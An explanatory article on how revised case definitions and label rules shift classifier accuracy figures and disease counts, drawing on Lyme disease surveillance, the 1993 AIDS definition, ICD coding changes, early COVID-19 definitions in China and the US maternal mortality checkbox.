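# How Changing Label Definitions Make Classifier Accuracy Figures Misleading

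## Case definitions, target categories and what an accuracy figure measures

A classifier sorts people, events or items by whether they belong to a category. Spam filters and fraud detectors are classifiers, and so is a program that searches medical records for patients with a particular disease. A classifier's accuracy figure depends on how the category is defined, because someone has to use that definition to judge whether each classification is correct. If an institution changes the definition but not the classifier, the figure can rise or fall, or people may keep citing the old figure after it has stopped being true.

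Epidemiologists have long faced the same problem. They count disease using a case definition, a health authority's written criteria for deciding who counts as a case. When the criteria or the counting methods change, the count can change even if the amount of disease does not. Such a change is called a surveillance artefact. Between 1996 and 2007, Connecticut used four methods of counting Lyme disease, a bacterial infection spread by ticks. *Effect of Surveillance Method on Reported Characteristics of Lyme Disease, Connecticut, 1996–2007* identifies the changes of method as the most likely main cause of the large swings in the state's figures.

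### The Lyme disease revision of 2022

Until 2022, a US health department that received a positive blood test for Lyme disease had to find out about the patient's symptoms before it could report a case to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). As infections increased, this became too much work for several of the worst-affected states. Massachusetts stopped mailing report forms to doctors in 2016 (Nagavedu, Eberhardt et al., *Electronic Health Record Data for Lyme Disease Surveillance, Massachusetts, USA, 2017–2018*, 2024), and New York also adopted its own method. From 1 January 2022, the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists, which writes the national case definitions, let high-incidence areas (fifteen states and the District of Columbia) count cases on laboratory evidence alone.

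Reported cases rose to 62,551 that year. In *Surveillance for Lyme Disease After Implementation of a Revised Case Definition*, Kugeler, Earley and colleagues (2024) compared this with an annual average of 37,118 in 2017–2019, leaving out the two years when the pandemic disrupted reporting. Cases rose 68.5% nationally, 72.9% in high-incidence areas and 10.0% in low-incidence areas, where health departments still had to collect clinical information. Kugeler and colleagues conclude that the rise likely reflects the new surveillance methods rather than a change in disease risk.

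Their state figures show where the extra cases came from:

| Area | Yearly average, 2017–2019 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 144 | 5,052 | +3,408% |
| New York | 4,345 | 16,798 | +287% |
| All other high-incidence areas | 30,068 | 37,884 | +26% |
| Low-incidence areas | 2,561 | 2,817 | +10% |
| United States | 37,118 | 62,551 | +68.5% |

Massachusetts and New York account for about two thirds of the national increase. Counts in the rest of the high-incidence group rose by 26%, close to what CDC expected. Before any counts under the new rule were published, Kugeler, Cervantes and colleagues used 2012–2018 records from ten high-incidence states to forecast that counts would average 1.2 times the old ones, in *Potential quantitative effect of a laboratory-based approach to Lyme disease surveillance*. The comparison is rough because the forecast gave small and large states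 equal weight, but it suggests that much of the jump came from two states that had already cut back on the investigations the old definition called for.

A comparison of different years can't rule out that 2022 was simply a bad year for ticks. Nsitem, Cram and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Changing case definition* by applying two definitions to the same years. The Canadian province of Nova Scotia moved to a laboratory-only definition in January 2023, and they used its records for 2018–2022. The former definition gave 1,745 confirmed cases and the current one 4,238, or 2.4 times as many. Incidence rose steadily under the current definition but fluctuated without a clear trend under the former one. This was partly because public health nurses had less time to follow up positive tests during and after the pandemic, which lowered the count under the former definition while laboratory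 positives were rising.

It is harder to tell which count is closer to the truth. Nsitem and colleagues are inclined to attribute the gap to under-reporting by busy doctors, but they accept that some of the additional patients may never have had qualifying symptoms.

### What a case definition contains

The United States adopted its first uniform set of case definitions in 1990. Wharton, Chorba and colleagues explain in *Case Definitions for Public Health Surveillance* that states and individual practitioners had until then each used their own criteria, which made areas hard to compare.

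A case definition uses up to three kinds of criteria. Clinical criteria are signs and symptoms, which for Lyme disease include an expanding rash at least 5 cm across, attacks of joint swelling, and facial palsy. Laboratory criteria list the accepted tests and how to interpret them. Exposure criteria, which European texts call epidemiological, concern how the person could have caught the disease. *Case definition for surveillance of Zika virus infection*, from the European Union's disease control agency (ECDC), uses all three. A probable case usually requires compatible symptoms such as rash or fever, a particular antibody in one blood sample, and a possible exposure, such as a recent stay in an area with known transmission. A confirmed case needs only a stronger laboratory result.

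The grades (suspected or possible, probable, confirmed) let an authority choose how strictly to count cases. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 28 April 2008 amending Decision 2002/253/EC* (2008) explains that the "possible" grade catches most real cases but also some false ones, while the "confirmed" grade admits few false cases but misses some real ones.

Much of the 2022 Lyme revision changed the grade given to positive laboratory reports with no clinical information. Under the previous definition, from CDC (2017), such a report made a "suspected" case, and states sent CDC only probable and confirmed cases. Under the definition from CDC (2022), a positive result on the recommended two-step blood test is a "probable" case in a high-incidence state, and so enters the national count. In a low-incidence state, the same result without clinical information remains "suspect". High-incidence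 states no longer use the "confirmed" grade.

CDC warns on its index of case definitions that doctors should not use them to diagnose or treat individual patients. A doctor can weigh everything known about one person, whereas a surveillance rule has to classify cases the same way in every office that applies it. Wharton and colleagues give the example of an adolescent boy with inflammation of both testicles, a complication of mumps, whose school is having a mumps outbreak. A doctor would reasonably diagnose mumps, but under the 1990 rule the boy counted as a case only if a laboratory isolated the virus.

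Antibodies to the Lyme bacterium can persist for years, so a positive test may also reflect an old infection. *Lyme Disease Testing Practices, Wisconsin, USA, 2016–2019* (Kugeler, Scotty and colleagues, 2025) found that, in one health system, 6% to 15% of the people who tested positive in a given year had also tested positive in an earlier year, and that these repeats became more common with age. This fits the national pattern in 2022, when reported incidence roughly doubled among people aged 65 and over but rose by only 11.5% among children aged five to nine. The people the revision added to the count differed, on average, from those already in it.

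Case definitions are routinely revised. CDC's *Lyme Disease Surveillance and Data* lists revisions to the Lyme disease definition in 1996, 2008, 2011, 2017 and 2022, and the 1993 revision of the AIDS definition has been much studied.

### From case definitions to accuracy figures

A classifier's target category is the counterpart of a case definition. It covers the people, events or items that the system is meant to find. The institution that runs the system usually decides what belongs in the category. For example, a bank decides what makes a payment suspicious, and a website decides what counts as harassment. To measure accuracy, somebody then gives each item in a sample a reference label, which evaluators treat as true when they mark the classifier's output right or wrong.

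Nagavedu and colleagues did this for a rule that finds Lyme disease in electronic health records. The rule flags a patient who has a positive Western blot (a confirmatory antibody test), or who has both a Lyme diagnosis code and a prescription for an antibiotic used to treat Lyme, dated within two weeks of each other. To develop it, state health department staff read 209 randomly chosen charts from two Massachusetts medical practices, filled in a standard form for each, and classified the patient under the 2017 case definition. One person judged each chart, and those judgements are the reference labels.

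Comparing flags with reference labels sorts every item into one of four cells. Take an invented sample of 1,000 patients, of whom 100 belong to the target category:

| | In the target category | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 860 |

The usual measures are ratios of these cells:

- Precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged items that belong to the category: 80 / 120, or 67%.
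- Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of the category that the classifier flags: 80 / 100, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of items outside the category that the classifier leaves unflagged: 860 / 900, or 96%.
- Overall accuracy is the share of all items that the classifier gets right: 940 / 1,000, or 94%.

Prevalence, the share of the population that belongs to the category, is 10% here. It affects how to interpret accuracy, because a classifier that flagged nobody would still be right about 900 of the 1,000 patients and score 90%.

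Many classifiers produce a score, and the institution flags items that score above a threshold it chooses. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank items, whatever the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen member of the category scores above a randomly chosen non-member, with ties counting as half. Suppose two members score 0.9 and 0.6, and three non-members score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The member scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

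All of these measures depend on the reference labels. Widening the category moves items from the right-hand column of the table to the left-hand column without changing any flags, and the measures do not all change in the same direction.

The Massachusetts study's precision figure depends heavily on which cases count as Lyme disease, even though the rule and the charts stay the same. The published figure is 82%, because 100 of the 122 reviewed charts that met the rule belonged to patients with confirmed, probable or suspected Lyme disease. Without the suspected cases, precision falls to 56% (68 of 122), and with only confirmed cases it falls to 34% (42 of 122).

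Accuracy figures also depend on how charts are sampled. The published sensitivity is 100%, yet reviewers found five cases among charts the rule would not have flagged. The team had read a larger share of the charts in some patient groups than in others. Weighting each group by its true size gives a sensitivity of about 92%, which is within the study's margin of error, and a precision of about 75%. The study provides no specificity for the general patient population because reviewers read only charts that already contained some sign of Lyme disease.

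### Drift and changed rules

An accuracy figure can go out of date for three different reasons, and the Massachusetts rule is exposed to all of them.

The population may change. If a warm spring brings more ticks, a larger share of the patients the rule flags will have the disease, so precision will rise.

The link between features and outcome may change. In 2019 US regulators cleared tests that use a second antibody assay in place of the Western blot. A patient given the newer test can have the same illness but no Western blot for the rule to detect. Nagavedu and colleagues say the rule therefore needs updating.

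An institution may also change the rule that assigns the label. Lamaakal (2026), in *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions*, calls this "rule-induced concept shift" and distinguishes it from ordinary drift, which is a gradual or sudden change in the data a classifier receives. Engineers normally have to infer drift from a run of errors or a shift in the statistics of incoming data. A rule change can give a stored record a different correct label without altering the data.

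Lamaakal defines the affected records exactly. Let D be the stored collection, and let Q_old and Q_new be the two rules, each of which assigns a label to every record z. The disagreement set is

Δ = { z in D : Q_old(z) ≠ Q_new(z) }.

Suppose a bank that treats payments above 5,000 as suspicious lowers the limit to 3,000. Only the labels of payments above 3,000 and up to 5,000 change, so those payments make up Δ. The size of Δ therefore depends on where the records lie as well as on how much of the rule's text has changed, so a small edit can relabel a large part of the collection while a long redraft may relabel almost none of it. If the bank's rule required a payment to be both foreign and large, changing the definition of "large" could not affect the label of a domestic payment.

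Δ consists of added cases, which meet only the new definition, and dropped cases, which meet only the old one. A pure widening has only added cases, but real revisions often have both, as the Lyme revision does. In the ten states that Kugeler and colleagues studied for their forecast, 55% of people with positive tests had counted as cases under the old rules. Another 23% had not counted because nobody had obtained their clinical information, and 18% because investigators had looked and decided that they were not cases. The new rule includes people from both of these uncounted groups.

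The new rule also drops some cases. Doctors could previously report a characteristic rash without a blood test, and in the five states able to check, such reports made up an average of 18% of confirmed cases. The national count also excludes patients with only a single unpaired antibody test. Because the rule both adds and drops cases, the forecast ratio of new to old counts ranged from 0.6 to 1.8 across states and years. Added and dropped cases can cancel in the total, so a ratio near 1 would not mean that the two rules agreed.

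The formal definition assumes that both rules return an answer for every record, an assumption that fails for the uninvestigated 23%. When a record lacks information that a rule needs, Lamaakal classes the record as ambiguous and sends a selection of such records to human annotators. The annotators can resolve these records only if the missing information still exists somewhere.

### Four places a definition can sit

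Lamaakal's method starts from a revision that the classifier's maintainers already know about. Readers of an accuracy figure often know less, because up to four definitions can be involved. Developers used the training definition to build the system, and the institution uses the operating definition to decide what to do with the output. Evaluators use the grading definition to mark the output right or wrong. The stated definition is the description given to readers.

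The Massachusetts study used the same definition for training and grading, namely the 2017 criteria with suspected cases included. The researchers then ran the rule on data from June to August 2022 and reported one case of Lyme disease per 1,000 patients. By then the official definition in Massachusetts rested on laboratory evidence, but the rule also flags patients who have a diagnosis and a prescription without a positive test. The rule's 82% precision therefore doesn't measure how many of the patients flagged that summer would have counted officially. The paper's discussion gives the precision for "chart review–confirmed Lyme disease", but "confirmed" cannot have its technical sense there, since only 34% of the charts met that grade. A careful reader can work this out from the paper, which sets out its criteria in full, but not from the 82% figure alone.

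The four definitions can differ for good reason. A bank, for example, may train a system on a broad definition of fraud but freeze accounts on a narrow one. The accuracy figure misleads when the definitions differ and readers aren't told. Telling them can be as simple as what CDC does, which is to list the years of its Lyme revisions beside the data. Nsitem and colleagues recommend explanatory notes in surveillance reports for the same reason.

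Case counts can also diverge when the text of a definition stays the same. The 2017 revision did not change how cases in high-incidence states were classified. Yet in 2017–2019 Massachusetts reported 2.1 cases of Lyme disease per 100,000 people, while neighbouring Connecticut reported 47.5. Both states reported under the same disease name and national definition. Massachusetts had stopped asking doctors for the information that the definition required, but readers could not tell this from the figures.

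## How epidemiologists separate a changed definition from a changed disease

A reported count depends on how much disease there is and on how much of it the reporting system picks up. Let N be the number of people who have the disease, and d the number of reported cases for each of them. The count is then N × d, and between two years

count₂ / count₁ = (N₂ / N₁) × (d₂ / d₁).

The case definition affects d, and so do testing, staffing and habit. For Lyme disease in the United States in 2022, the left-hand side was 1.685, and dividing that number between the two ratios on the right requires more information. Epidemiologists have found such information in the details of the new reports, old records they can reclassify, the shape of an epidemic curve, and places that have not yet changed their definition.

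### AIDS in the United States, 1993

Before 1993, CDC generally counted Americans with HIV as AIDS cases once they developed a condition on a list it had last revised in 1987. Most were opportunistic illnesses, which are infections and cancers that take hold once HIV has damaged the immune system. On 1 January 1993, CDC widened the definition to include anyone with HIV who had fewer than 200 CD4 cells per microlitre of blood, or whose CD4 cells made up less than 14% of their lymphocytes. CD4 cells are white blood cells that HIV destroys, and the count typically falls below 200 before the first opportunistic illness appears. CDC also added tuberculosis of the lungs, recurrent pneumonia and invasive cervical cancer to the list.

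CDC added the three illnesses after a public dispute over its first proposal, which would have added only the CD4 threshold. Activists, and doctors who treated women with HIV, objected that the 1987 list rested largely on illnesses seen in gay men, so women and people who injected drugs could die of HIV without being counted as AIDS cases. The definition also affected disability benefits, because the Social Security Administration drew on it when deciding claims. Case reports from 1993 support part of the objection. Of the 5,371 people reported that year with one of the three added illnesses, 26% were women, compared with 16% of all cases, and 48% were heterosexuals who injected drugs.

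Health departments reported 103,500 AIDS cases among people aged 13 and over in 1993, up 111% from 49,016 in 1992, according to CDC's *Impact of the Expanded AIDS Surveillance Case Definition for Adolescents and Adults*. Because the reports recorded which criteria each person met, CDC could split the total. Of these people, 48,068 met the old criteria, 2% fewer than the year before. The other 55,432 qualified only under the new criteria, about nine in ten of them because of a low CD4 count alone.

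Much of the jump was a backlog of people who already met the wider definition when it took effect. Once such a backlog has been counted, only people who newly meet the definition are added. Health departments reported 33,875 cases in the first quarter of 1993 and 18,957 in the fourth, and 56% of the year's cases were based on diagnoses made in earlier years. CDC had expected a 75% rise and attributed the larger actual rise to how quickly health departments adopted the new criteria.

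CDC warned against reading the 2% fall as the real trend, even though it compares the same criteria in both years. Under the old rule, a health department learned of a patient when an opportunistic illness appeared. Under the new rule, it could report the same patient earlier, from a laboratory result, and might then never record pneumonia that the patient already had or developed later that year. That patient would be missing from the 1993 old-definition count but would have been included if the definition had not been revised. The opposite error was also possible, because staff who followed up a low CD4 count sometimes discovered an old-definition illness that nobody would otherwise have reported. In the notation above, the new rule changed d for the old definition by altering what people looked for and wrote down.

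Cases in children provide a rough independent check, because CDC did not change the definition for those under 13. Reported cases in this group rose by 24%, from 783 to 968. However, nearly all of these children had caught HIV from their mothers, so the increase reflects the epidemic among women and cannot represent the epidemic as a whole.

CDC therefore went a step further and estimated when the people counted on CD4 cells alone would have met the old criteria. CDC's *Trends in AIDS Diagnosis and Reporting Under the Expanded Surveillance Definition* sets out the procedure:

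1. Take the people reported only because of a low CD4 count.
2. Use a separate CDC-sponsored study of people with HIV to estimate how long someone with a given count goes before the first opportunistic illness. For this group the median was 19 months.
3. Give each person an estimated date of illness on that basis.
4. Add the estimated illnesses to those that doctors had actually diagnosed, quarter by quarter, and correct both for late reports.

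At the median, someone whose count fell below 200 in March 1993 would have met the old definition in October 1994, and so does not belong in the 1993 total. Someone with a low count from 1991 might belong in the total for 1992 or 1993. Counted this way, there were about 60,000 new old-definition cases in 1992 and 62,000 in 1993, a rise of 3% instead of 111%. Within that total, cases fell by 1% among gay and bisexual men, but rose by 8% among people who injected drugs and by 23% among people infected through heterosexual contact.

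The projection needs reports that record which criterion each person met, and an independent estimate of how long people take to go from meeting the new criterion to meeting the old one. CDC noted that the projection could be too high because some people with low counts would die before developing an opportunistic illness, or too low because some already had one that nobody had reported. Preliminary corrections for both would have raised the 1992 figure by about 2% and the 1993 figure by about 3%.

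CDC had too little data to estimate how long people with the three added illnesses would take to develop an illness on the old list, so it left them in the totals, where they made up 4% of the 1992 estimate and 8% of the 1993 one. Removing them all leaves about 57,600 and 57,000, a fall of 1%, but that removes too many, because some of these people would soon have met the old criteria anyway. AIDS under the old definition was therefore roughly level, and the method could not show whether it was rising or falling slightly. The 19-month figure also holds only while treatment stays the same. If a better drug delayed the illnesses, a projection based on earlier patients would place too many of them too early.

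### Coding the same deaths twice

CDC had to reconstruct the old count because staff had gathered the 1993 reports under the new rule. Dual coding avoids this problem by taking records compiled before the change and labelling each one under both definitions. The Nova Scotia study of Lyme disease did this, and national statistics offices have long done it with death certificates. An institution that runs a classifier can do the same with stored records.

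On a US death certificate, a doctor writes down the chain of conditions that led to the death. Coders, mostly using software, then apply the rules of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) to select one underlying cause. The United States moved from the ninth revision of the ICD to the tenth for deaths from 1999 onwards, which raised the number of categories from about 5,000 to about 8,000 and changed some of the rules for choosing among the conditions listed. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, took 1.85 million certificates from 1996, which already had ninth-revision codes, and coded them again under the tenth. For each cause they calculated a comparability ratio:

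C = deaths assigned to the cause under the new revision / deaths assigned to it under the old revision.

The numerator and denominator cover the same people, so N cancels and C directly estimates d₂ / d₁. For septicemia, or blood poisoning, the count went from 17,791 to 21,258, a ratio of 1.1949. Part of the increase came about because the tenth revision treats pneumonia as the consequence of a much wider range of conditions, so septicemia now becomes the underlying cause when a certificate lists both. The tenth revision also classifies septic shock under septicemia, whereas the old one classified it under ill-defined symptoms.

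To compare years on either side of the change, an analyst multiplies the earlier count by the comparability ratio. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratios for 113 Selected Causes of Death* uses septicemia as an example. Wisconsin recorded 317 septicemia deaths in 1998 and 376 in 1999, an apparent rise of 19%. Multiplying the 1998 count by the ratio of 1.19 gives 377 (the department prints 379, apparently because it used the unrounded ratio). Either figure is close to the 1999 count, so deaths from septicemia had hardly changed.

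The department gives a 95% range of 375 to 383 for its adjusted number, but that range reflects only the sampling error in the ratio. Deaths also vary by chance from year to year, by about 38 in either direction for a yearly count near 380. A state with so few deaths could therefore miss a real change of several per cent even if the ratio were exact.

The same multiplication works well for some causes and badly for others:

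| Cause and place | 1998, as coded | 1998, adjusted | 1999 | Apparent change | Change after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Septicemia, Wisconsin | 317 | 379 | 376 | +19% | −1% |
| Influenza and pneumonia, United States | 91,871 | 64,144 | 63,686 | −31% | −1% |
| Motor vehicle accidents, Wisconsin | 753 | 642 | 761 | +1% | +19% |
| Alzheimer's disease, Wisconsin | 513 | 797 | 1,169 | +128% | +47% |

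For influenza and pneumonia, the adjustment removes an apparent sudden drop in deaths that would have looked like a public health success. For motor vehicle accidents, it turns almost no change into a rise. The ratio of 0.85 came from a strict reading of the tenth revision, under which a certificate had to make clear that a *motor* vehicle was involved. US officials then decided that an accident on a highway or road was enough, and the ratio became 0.9754. With that figure, the adjusted count for 1998 is 734 and the rise shrinks to 4%, provided that Wisconsin's coding for 1999 followed the revised reading. The accuracy of a comparability ratio therefore depends on how closely the rule that the coders tested matches the rule that went into use.

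Alzheimer's disease went wrong because the mix of cases had moved. Under the ninth revision, a certificate that mentioned "Alzheimer's-type dementia" went into a separate category, presenile dementia. Under the tenth, any mention of Alzheimer's counts as Alzheimer's disease. The added cases are therefore nearly all of the old presenile dementia deaths, and the ratio is close to

(Alzheimer's deaths + presenile dementia deaths) / Alzheimer's deaths.

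In 1996, the ratio of Alzheimer's and presenile dementia deaths combined to Alzheimer's deaths alone was (21,397 + 11,877) / 21,397, or 1.56, close to the published ratio of 1.55. By 1998, Alzheimer's deaths had grown only to 22,725 while presenile dementia deaths had reached 15,672, so the ratio was 1.69. Anderson and colleagues thought it could be as high as 1.8 or 1.9 for 1999. Even 1.9 would bring Wisconsin's adjusted count only to 975, well short of the 1,169 deaths recorded. The remainder may be a real increase, or Wisconsin's doctors may have used the two terms in different proportions from doctors elsewhere. Because these proportions can differ, Anderson and colleagues advise caution in applying national ratios to a single state, age group or race.

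The sample also lacked most of the certificates that the coding software rejected, which made up about a fifth of the total. Staff had coded fewer than 14,000 of the more than 450,000 rejects by hand when the study appeared. Rejects included rare causes, maternal deaths and complications of surgery, along with certificates whose wording the software could not recognise. The study is therefore most reliable for records that are easy to classify. Anderson and colleagues argue that this should seldom bias the ratios they published, and they withheld ratios for causes that the sample clearly covered poorly. The ratio for bacterial infection of the blood in newborns was 0.91, a fall of 9%, but they traced this mainly to programming errors in the software and expected the corrected ratio to show a rise.

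Despite these weaknesses, dual coding is the only one of these methods that shows where each record went. The paired codes show that a substantial number of deaths were reclassified from pneumonia to cancer and others from cancer to HIV, even though cancer's ratio of 1.0068 suggests little change.

### Seven definitions in seven weeks

Epidemiologists could not reclassify cases from the first weeks of COVID-19 in China, because most people whom the early definitions excluded had never been tested and so had no record to reclassify. In *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve*, Tsang, Wu and colleagues (2020) instead tried to estimate the number of missing cases from the curve.

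China's National Health Commission issued seven versions of its definition of a COVID-19 case between 15 January and 3 March 2020. The first was very narrow, requiring a link to Wuhan or to a live-animal or seafood ("wet") market there, four clinical signs of viral pneumonia, and a full genetic sequence of the virus from a respiratory sample. The second version, three days later, accepted the quicker PCR test in place of sequencing and no longer required that antibiotics had failed. The third changed only how doctors graded severity. The fourth, on 27 January, accepted links to other affected areas and required two of three kinds of clinical evidence. The fifth, on 4 February, allowed doctors in Hubei, the province around Wuhan, to diagnose cases from chest scans without a laboratory test. The sixth removed that category two weeks later, and the seventh added antibody tests.

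The method rests on how an epidemic looks on a logarithmic scale. If infections grow exponentially at a daily rate r, and the definition in force catches a share d of them, then t days after the start

log(cases) = log(initial infections) + r × t + log(d).

When reported cases are plotted over time, growth in the disease sets the slope of the line, and a wider definition raises every later point by a fixed amount. An analyst who knows when the definition changed can estimate the size of that step separately from the slope. Fitting a single line through all the points without accounting for the step will make the slope too steep.

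Suppose that infections grow by 8% a day and that, over ten days, a new definition doubles the share detected. Infections multiply by about 2.2 and reported cases by about 4.5. Anyone who reads the reports as infections will infer growth of 15% a day and a doubling time of less than five days, when the true doubling time is almost nine. This invented case comes close to what Tsang and colleagues found for Wuhan before the lockdown of 23 January:

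| | Wuhan | Rest of Hubei | Rest of mainland China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily growth rate, definitions ignored | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Daily growth rate, adjusted | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Doubling time in days, definitions ignored | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Doubling time in days, adjusted | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The error carries over into the basic reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects at the start of an outbreak. It was between 1.8 and 2.0 with the adjusted growth rates and between 2.8 and 3.5 with the unadjusted ones. Tsang and colleagues suspect that this bias affected some of the high early estimates of how fast the virus spread.

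In their full model, they arranged cases by the date symptoms began and fitted Wuhan, the rest of Hubei and the rest of the country separately. They let the growth rate change once, at the lockdown, and delayed the lockdown's effect to account for the time between infection and symptoms. To allow for backfill, they let each step begin up to ten days before the new definition took effect, because patients who were already ill might not be diagnosed until after the change.

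On these assumptions, the share of infections that became confirmed cases rose 7.1 times from the first version to the second, 2.8 times from the second to the fourth, and 4.2 times from the fourth to the fifth. Multiplying these increases makes the share under the fifth version more than 80 times that under the first. If the fifth version had applied throughout, the model estimates that China would have had 232,000 confirmed cases by 20 February, compared with the 55,508 it reported. The uncertainty range is wide, from 161,000 to 359,000. Allowing 15 days of backfill instead of ten raised the central estimate to 253,000.

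The 232,000 estimate also depends on laboratories being able to test everyone who qualified, which they could not do in January, so changing the definition alone would not have found those people. The same problem affects the steps. The switch from genome sequencing to PCR loosened the definition and sped up the laboratories at the same time. The model estimates the whole change in d, and the case curve cannot be used to tell which of the two mattered more. Tsang and colleagues acknowledge that extra testing has a similar effect to a broader definition. In the United States, for example, cases climbed quickly once laboratories went from fewer than 300 tests a day to more than 10,000.

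The step at the fifth version is the hardest to interpret. That version's most conspicuous change was the category of cases diagnosed from scans, but the model used laboratory-confirmed cases, so those patients cannot account for the step directly. They may have contributed indirectly, since each one left a laboratory test free for someone else. The model also assumes that every revision had the same effect in all regions, although the scan category applied only in Hubei. The method works only if growth follows a simple curve apart from the known changes. With ten days of backfill, the steps for the fourth and fifth versions begin around 17 and 25 January, on either side of the lockdown, so any change in behaviour that the model's single turning point missed could be mistaken for a change in detection.

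Other researchers made a much smaller correction. Hubei began to apply the fifth version on 12 February, and *Survival-Convolution Models for Predicting COVID-19 Cases and Assessing Effects of Mitigation Strategies* treats that day and the next, when China reported 19,198 cases, as outliers. *Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media* also adjusts only for 12 February, on the ground that the other revisions were relatively minor and did not coincide with abrupt changes in the daily counts. But the absence of a visible jump is weak evidence that a revision was minor, because when cases are doubling every few days and backfill spreads each jump over a week or more, a large change in detection can look like ordinary growth. Tsang and colleagues have some outside support for a large correction. They estimate that 92% of cases before 23 January went undetected, and a separate study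 by Li and colleagues had put the share at about 85%.

### A checkbox adopted state by state

When a change reaches different places at different times, the places it has not yet reached can serve as a comparison group. The United States unintentionally created such a comparison when it tried to improve its count of maternal deaths. A maternal death is the death of a woman during pregnancy or within 42 days of its end, from a cause that the pregnancy brought about or made worse. The official count missed many of these deaths because doctors often left pregnancy off the death certificate. In 2003 the standard certificate gained a checkbox asking whether the woman had been pregnant at death or in the year before. If a woman between 10 and 54 had died of a medical condition and somebody had ticked the relevant box, the coding system recorded a maternal death, whatever else the certificate contained.

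Four states had the checkbox in 2003, and the last adopted it in 2017. Our World in Data's *The rise in reported maternal mortality rates in the US* (2024) explains how this staggered adoption produced a false trend. In a typical state, the reported rate doubled from about 10 to about 20 deaths per 100,000 live births when the checkbox arrived, then stayed level. Because states made the change in different years, the national rate rose steadily over 14 years, which looked far more like worsening care than a single jump would have. Researchers at CDC's National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) estimated that the rate would have been flat between 2003 and 2017 if every state had adopted the checkbox at once, or if none had.

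A more formal version of this comparison is called difference-in-differences. Suppose one state adopts the checkbox and its rate rises from 10 to 19, while the rate in states without it rises from 10 to 11 over the same years. This suggests the first state's rate would have risen by 1 without the checkbox, so the checkbox accounts for 8 of the 9. *Trends in Maternal, Fetal, and Infant Mortality in the US, 2000-2023* (Park, Bilinski and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to all 50 states, comparing each state that adopted the checkbox with states that had not yet adopted it.

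They found that the checkbox added 6.78 deaths per 100,000 births to the reported rate, or 66% of the rise between 2000 and 2019. That leaves a real increase of about 3.5 per 100,000. But maternal deaths are rare and state figures fluctuate, so the 95% confidence interval for the checkbox's share is wide, from 14% to 117%. The checkbox could explain all of the rise or only a small part of it. Park and colleagues therefore also tracked a narrower rate that excludes deaths with vague causes, where the checkbox had the most effect. That rate stayed between about 7 and 10 per 100,000 from 2000 to 2020.

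The method depends on the late-adopting states being a fair guide to what would have happened in the early-adopting states without the checkbox. It also can't separate an artefact from a real change after 2017, because by then every state had the checkbox and none was left for comparison.

In *Maternal mortality in the United States* (2024), Joseph, Lisonkova and colleagues compared deaths from before the checkbox spread (1999–2002) with deaths from after every state had it (2018–2021), without using the adoption dates. In both periods, they counted a death only if the certificate mentioned pregnancy among the causes, so a ticked checkbox alone was not enough. The rate rose from 9.65 to 23.6 per 100,000 births under the official method, but only from 10.2 to 10.4 under this fixed rule.

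Their breakdown by cause supports the view that the checkbox was adding deaths that had little to do with pregnancy. Under the official method, maternal deaths with cancer also listed on the certificate had risen 46-fold. The checkbox accounted for 87% of deaths from existing medical conditions that pregnancy had supposedly aggravated, but only 38% of deaths from obstetric causes such as haemorrhage. Some boxes were ticked by mistake. Veronica Gillispie-Bell, who directs Louisiana's maternal mortality review committee, told NPR's *How bad is maternal mortality in the U.S.?* (2024) that her committee commonly finds the pregnancy box ticked for men of 70. When states checked such records in 2024, about 26% of those they could verify contained checkbox errors, according to CDC's *Maternal Mortality Data*. Many of these records were for women of 45 or over, and CDC's existing procedures would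 have corrected them.

CDC rejected the reanalysis in a written statement to NPR, saying that the researchers' methods "are known to produce a substantial undercount of maternal mortality." The objection is reasonable, because the checkbox was added to catch pregnancies that doctors fail to mention among the causes of death. A constant undercount would make the level too low but leave the trend intact. The trend would be wrong only if the undercount grew, and the AIDS revision shows how that could happen. A doctor who has ticked a box for pregnancy may feel less need to write it out. If so, the written causes became less complete after the checkbox was introduced, and the fixed rule would hide part of any real increase. Evidence that doctors' habits did not change would strengthen Joseph and colleagues' result.

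Some researchers still hold that part of the long rise was real. *Pregnancy-related death rates by county, race, and ethnicity in the US, 2000–2019* points out that half the states had the checkbox by 2007 and that rates went on rising afterwards. But the other half were still adopting it, which would itself be expected to push the national rate up. The paper also reports a rise between 2018 and 2019, when every state had the checkbox. This is stronger evidence, but it covers a single year. An earlier study in *JAMA* also reported large increases, but NCHS's own experts wrote to the journal that its failure to account for the checkbox had biased its findings, as the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How the false narrative of skyrocketing maternal mortality gained traction* (2024) recounts. So CDC and its critics largely agree about the years before 2018. Both sides also accept the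 gap between Black and white women, which is about threefold under the official method and remains under the fixed rule.

They disagree about what came next. NCHS had stopped publishing a national rate in 2008 because of doubts about the data. It resumed with deaths from 2018, no longer relying on the checkbox for women aged 45 and over. The official rate then rose from 17.4 in 2018 to 32.9 in 2021. Robert Anderson, CDC's chief of mortality statistics, conceded to CNN that "we went from underestimating to overestimating", but said he was fairly confident that the increases since 2018 were real (Washington Examiner, *Maternal mortality crisis may be greatly overstated by measurement change, study finds*).

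His argument about the timing is good. With the checkbox in every state and the coding rule fixed, d should have been roughly constant from 2018 to 2021, even if it was too high. Park and colleagues' narrower rate also jumped, to 18.9 in 2021, before falling to 10.2 in 2022. They link the peak to the pandemic, particularly the Delta variant. Joseph and colleagues could not have seen the peak because they averaged the four years from 2018 to 2021. A short, severe rise in 2021 is therefore consistent with a flat trend over the previous two decades.

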